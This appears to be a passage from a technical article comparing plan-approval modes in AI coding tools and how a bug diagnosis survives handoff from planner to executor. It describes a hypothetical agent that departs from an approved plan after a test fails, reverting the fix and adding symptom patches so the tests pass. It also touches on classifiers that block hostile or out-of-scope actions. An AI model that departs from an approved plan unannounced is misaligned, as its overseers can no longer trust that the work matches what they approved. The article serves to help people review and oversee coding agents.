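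Sending back the whole history has a drawback too, since a planner that rereads its old argument may simply agree with it. *DistDebug-Bench* recommends that future scaffolds gather evidence for each hypothesis separately and remove hypotheses that the evidence has ruled out. It doesn't test this, but a short record could do much of the work. For the failed edit to `basket.py`, it might look like this:

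```
TRIED      basket.py: rewrote the line that passes the list along
RESULT     test_invoice fails at the same line of invoice.py,
           with the original error message
OBSERVED   the value is already None when basket.py receives it
NEXT       find where the None comes from
```

The observation in the third line matters most because it rules out `basket.py` and sends the planner back toward `parser.py`. The test result alone shows only that the edit didn't work, so `basket.py` could still need a different edit. The executor can get the observation by printing one value before it returns the bug to the planner, which takes far less work than a new diagnosis.

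## What happens to the diagnosis in plan-approval modes?

In most plan-approval modes, the agent that wrote the plan also makes the edits in the same conversation. Approval changes what the agent is allowed to do, but its context still includes everything it found while planning. The diagnosis has to be handed off only when the executor starts with a fresh context, in which case the plan must contain it.

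Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cline all have a mode where the tool investigates first and edits only after a person agrees. Aider's architect mode has no separate investigation phase, but it can pause for approval between the architect's proposal and the editor's changes if automatic acceptance is off.

### How approval works in each tool

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in plan mode reads files, runs shell commands to explore, and writes a plan, but doesn't edit the source. The user can approve the plan and let Claude work without routine prompts, approve it and check every edit, or ask for changes. The user can also press a keyboard shortcut to edit the plan in a text editor.

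Cursor's *Plan Mode* describes a similar sequence. The agent asks questions, searches the code and writes a plan, which the user can edit as a Markdown file before clicking a button to build it. Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* describes how Copilot users can also comment inline on the plan file, and they can't approve the plan while any feedback is unsent. In January, GitHub (2026) described a plan mode for Copilot's terminal version that includes a panel for reviewing the plan.

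The `/plan` command switches the active Codex conversation into plan mode, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. Daniel Vaughan's *Planning Mode in Practice* (2026) explains that in this mode Codex may read, search and ask questions, but may not change files or run commands that change anything until the user approves. Cline's *Plan & Act* describes a Plan mode and an Act mode that the user switches between, and Cline can edit files only in Act mode.

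The table compares the tools. The dates are those of the documentation, since the features themselves change often.

| Tool | Before approval | Form of the plan | What carries it out | Check on later departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (September 2026) | Reads files and runs commands | Text the user can edit | The same session, unless the user clears the planning context | The user can choose to approve each edit |
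| Cursor (August 2026) | Searches the code and asks questions | Markdown file the user can edit | An agent started by the user, though it is unclear how much of the conversation it keeps | To-do list |
| Copilot in VS Code (November 2026) | Researches the project and asks questions | File the user can edit and comment on | The same session, or a new one that gets only the plan | The user can require confirmation of actions |
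| Codex (March to June 2026) | Reads, searches and asks questions | Text in the conversation, revised by replying | Probably the same conversation | One mode asks before each action |
| Cline (undated) | Reads the code | Conversation, with an optional Markdown file | The same conversation, possibly with another model | To-do list |
| Aider, architect mode (undated) | The architect writes a proposal | Text in the chat | An editor model, in a separate request | None once the user accepts |
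| Aider, with automatic acceptance (undated) | No approval step | Text in the chat | An editor model, in a separate request | None |

Asking an agent to plan first is a weaker safeguard than using a plan mode. A user can tell Copilot to propose a plan and wait for approval, but Microsoft warns that this guides the agent without changing its permissions. Classmethod's Japanese article *計画→実行のVS Code Planエージェント。カスタムエージェントの参照実装としても使えます* shows that the instructions for the built-in Plan agent in an older version of Copilot forbade it to start implementing, and that its tools included search but no way to edit files.

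Claude Code's plan mode normally blocks edits, but it doesn't if the user started the session with "bypass permissions" mode available. The pause for approval then depends on the model following its instructions.

### Diagnosing without editing

The ban on edits also limits the diagnosis, because an agent that can't create files can't write a reproduction test in the project. It can still run existing code where the tool allows commands. For the shop bug, this one is enough:

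```
python -c "from parser import parse_items; print(parse_items(''))"
```

The command prints `None`, which confirms the first link in the chain without changing anything. In Claude Code, a second model, the classifier, normally decides whether such a command may run during planning. If the classifier isn't available, Claude Code prompts the user for any command outside a built-in read-only set.

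Many bugs need more than one line to reproduce, such as those that require a test database or several requests in a particular order. The planner has to diagnose these bugs mostly by reading, and the plan will list the reproduction test as a later step. Microsoft's outline of a good plan also puts tests after the implementation steps. The user therefore approves an explanation of the bug before anything has confirmed it. Yet in the experiments on handoff records, a failing test was among the most useful things a planner could give an executor.

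One way around this is to approve the plan in two parts. The user can let the agent write and run the failing test, then have it return to planning with the result. The bug-fix example in OpenAI's *Codex Manual* doesn't use plan mode. The user supplies the steps that trigger the bug and tells Codex to reproduce it before proposing a patch. The manual recommends plan mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe.

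### When approval is a handoff

Suppose Claude Code has traced the empty order from `parser.py` to `invoice.py`, but its plan contains only the line "return an empty list from `parse_items`". If the user approves and the session continues, the executor still has the error message, the four files and the output of the command above, so the incomplete plan doesn't hinder it. But the person reviewing the plan may read nothing else, and the plan omits the reason the parser is at fault.

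If the executor starts with a fresh context, it has the instruction but, like the reviewer, lacks the findings that `shipping.py` uses the same value and that `basket.py` only passes it along.

The word "handoff" can be misleading in Copilot. The Plan agent that Classmethod examined has a `handoffs` setting, which creates a button for moving from planning to implementation. The button selects a different agent and fills in the prompt "Start implementation". That prompt contains no diagnosis, so the arrangement can work only because the new agent can see the earlier conversation. Aider's *Chat modes* describes a one-model version of this. The user discusses the problem in "ask" mode, which never changes files, then switches to "code" mode and types "go ahead".

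By contrast, a Copilot user can hand over the work by opening a new session and attaching the saved plan. According to Microsoft, this shares the plan but not the whole conversation. Microsoft's *Knowledge check*, a quiz for people learning Copilot, lists two other ways to hand over the work, either to a terminal agent that works in the background or to a cloud agent that prepares a pull request.

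If a Claude Code user turns on the `showClearContextOnPlanAccept` setting, the first option for approving a plan also clears the planning context. An April 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation still described an offer to clear the context with every kind of approval. The developer nhcarrigan reported in an issue that version 2.1.81 hid the option by default. Clearing the context removes old file contents and dead ends, but also any part of the diagnosis that the plan left out.

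Cline's `/newtask` command carries some of the context into a new task. According to *How to Use Cline Plan Mode Effectively*, a software vendor's guide, it includes four things: the plan, the work done so far, the relevant files and the next steps. The list doesn't include hypotheses the planner rejected, so someone who uses the command partway through a difficult bug should add them.

Users can switch models between planning and implementation while keeping the same conversation. Copilot users can approve a plan without running it, select a cheaper model, and ask it to implement the plan in that conversation. Cline users can set one model for planning and another for acting. Because the second model reads the first one's conversation, this is closer to passing on the full trace, which worked somewhat better than notes in KC and Budathoki's experiment. But the conversation must fit in the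 second model's context window, and Cline's *Plan smarter, code faster* cautions users who switch models to watch for differences in context window size.

Details can also be lost within the same conversation. On longer tasks, OpenAI explains, Codex may automatically summarize the conversation and discard what seems less relevant. If that happens between the diagnosis and the edit, the executor works from a summary that no one reviewed. It is therefore worth asking for a complete plan even when the context will be kept. *plan prompt*, a copy of a change to the instructions for Codex's plan mode, requires the plan to be detailed enough to hand over.

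### What a reviewer can catch in the shop bug

Imagine that the agent has looked only at the crash and proposes this:

```
1. In invoice.py, make total return 0 when items is None.
2. Add a test that an empty order totals 0.
3. Run the test suite.
```

Even a reviewer who doesn't know the code can see a problem with the plan, which puts the fix where the program crashes and never explains why `items` is `None`. In Claude Code, the reviewer can choose "No, keep planning" and ask where the `None` comes from and what else uses the value. The agent can answer both by reading the code, without permission to edit it. This is the best time to ask, because the guard will pass its test and nothing will prompt the reviewer to ask later.

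A reviewer could also reasonably approve this plan. Microsoft suggests checking whether a plan stays within scope, fits the project, states its decisions and assumptions, and includes tests that show the change works without breaking anything. The guard meets nearly all of these criteria, since it solves the reported problem in one small step and comes with a test. Microsoft's check for unrelated changes might even count against the correct fix, because an edit to `parser.py` looks unrelated to an invoice crash until someone explains the connection.

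Microsoft's example is a request to add pagination to a product list, where there is no failure to explain. When the plan is for a bug fix, the reviewer should also check whether it names a cause, and whether the planner saw evidence of that cause or only inferred it from the code.

Suppose the reviewer does ask, and the agent returns with a better plan:

```
Cause: parse_items returns None for an empty order line.
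1. In parser.py, return [] instead.
2. Test that invoice.py and shipping.py accept an empty order.
3. Run the test suite.
```

The reviewer approves the plan and lets the agent work alone. The agent changes the parser, and an old test that expects `None` fails. The agent then restores the original return value, adds one guard in `invoice.py` and another in `shipping.py`, and reruns the tests, which all pass. The plan was right and the diagnosis was in the agent's context throughout, yet the shop ends up with two patches that treat symptoms. Reviewing the plan could not have caught this, because the agent departed from the plan after it was approved.

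### Catching a change of course

A user who chose to approve each edit would see the guard before it went in, and might notice that the plan only called for testing `invoice.py`. This is the strongest check Claude Code's approval menu offers, but it depends on the user's attention. Anthropic recommends auto mode, which removes most prompts, partly to reduce "prompt fatigue". Someone who has approved 30 harmless edits may not read the next one closely.

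Auto mode doesn't replace that reader. Its classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request, affect unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to follow hostile instructions the agent has read. By default it also blocks the agent from disabling tests that protect security behavior. Adding an ordinary guard to an invoice function is none of these, so these rules give no grounds for blocking it.

The to-do lists are even weaker. Cline's Focus Chain feature tracks progress against the plan in a visible list. The list could show "fix the parser" as finished even if the agent later undid the fix, and the user would have to open the file to find out.

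A simple program could compare the files that the plan says to edit with the files the agent changed. The plan calls for an edit only in `parser.py`, so the program would flag both guards. It would miss an incorrect edit to `parser.py`, such as one that makes the parser return a list with one empty string. To catch that, someone has to compare the finished change with the cause stated in the plan, which is easiest if the plan appears next to the code in the pull request.

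The agent should have returned to planning because the old test that expects `None` contradicts the plan's assumption that no code relies on that value. In Claude Code, approval ends plan mode, and the user has to switch it on again. Cline advises users to return to planning when they meet unexpected complexity. An experimental setting in the older version of Copilot lets the agent switch to planning itself. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a coding tool whose agent can start planning when a task looks ambiguous. In both of these tools, the model decides when to plan, and there is no fixed rule such as returning to planning after two failed patches.

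### When the user corrects the plan by hand

Editing the plan file seems safer than explaining a correction in chat, but only if the executor reads the new version. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Models ignore manual plan edits*, a user describes editing a plan file to correct the folders where the agent was supposed to download documentation. The agent still used the old folders.

When a conversation continues after approval, the original plan is still in the context, and a model could follow it by mistake. That probably wasn't the whole problem here, because a second agent, which the user had started in a side chat and given the full plan, also used the old folders. Cursor may have supplied an outdated copy of the plan. A single report can't show how common this is, or whether Cursor has since fixed it.

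Copilot's review controls save the user's edits to the plan file before submitting the approval, which should prevent the second kind of error. The first kind remains possible in any tool that keeps the context. A reviewer who changes `invoice.py` to `parser.py` in a plan should also explain the correction in the chat, so that the agent has a reason to prefer the new plan to the old one still in its context.

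### Evidence that reviewing plans helps

The makers of these tools say that planning improves results, but they base this on their own experience. When it introduced plan mode, Cursor reported that most of its new features begin with a written plan and that this had significantly improved the code. The post on Cline's blog claims that planning makes up for the time it takes "many times over" in speed and quality. Neither source gives figures, and both are mainly about building features.

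Cline's published usage data, reported in Baumann's *Plan/Act model usage patterns in Cline*, cover one week shortly before the expected move to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 42.6% of planning tasks and 46.6% of execution tasks. Among users who chose different models for the two modes, the most popular pair was Claude Opus 4.1 for planning and Sonnet 4 for execution, which made up 25.3% of such combinations. So some users pay for a stronger planner and save on the executor. Microsoft suggests the same split for Copilot, but warns that retries and rework can cost more than the cheaper model saves.

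These numbers measure which models people chose, not how often users edited or rejected a plan or whether the approved plans led to better fixes. Even a count of rejections would be hard to interpret, since users could approve 95% of a tool's plans because the plans are excellent or because they aren't checking them carefully.

Experiments on agents without human reviewers suggest that a reviewer's improvements to a plan may not lead to a better fix. The agents that Oota and colleagues tested mostly departed from their own written plans.

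Researchers could measure what approval adds by asking developers to review a mix of plans for real bugs, some that fix the cause and some that fix only the symptom. The researchers would count how many bad plans and how many good plans the developers reject. Agents would then carry out the approved plans, and the researchers would check the patches for related failures like the one in `shipping.py`. A second group of developers would spend the same amount of time reviewing only finished patches, to test whether review is more effective before or after the edit.

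### Which bugs are worth planning

Cline recommends plan mode for a tricky bug when the user isn't sure what is wrong. xAI advises users to skip it for obvious bug fixes, and Daniel Vaughan calls it wasteful for single-file fixes.

These recommendations are compatible if someone already knows the cause. But in the shop program, the message `'NoneType' object is not iterable` makes the bug look obvious, and a guard in one file makes the error go away. The correct fix is also in one file, but a different one. A developer who skips planning because the change looks small has already assumed where the fault is. The developer can check that assumption with one question, and if the agent can show where the `None` comes from, the developer can let it make the edit without a formal plan.
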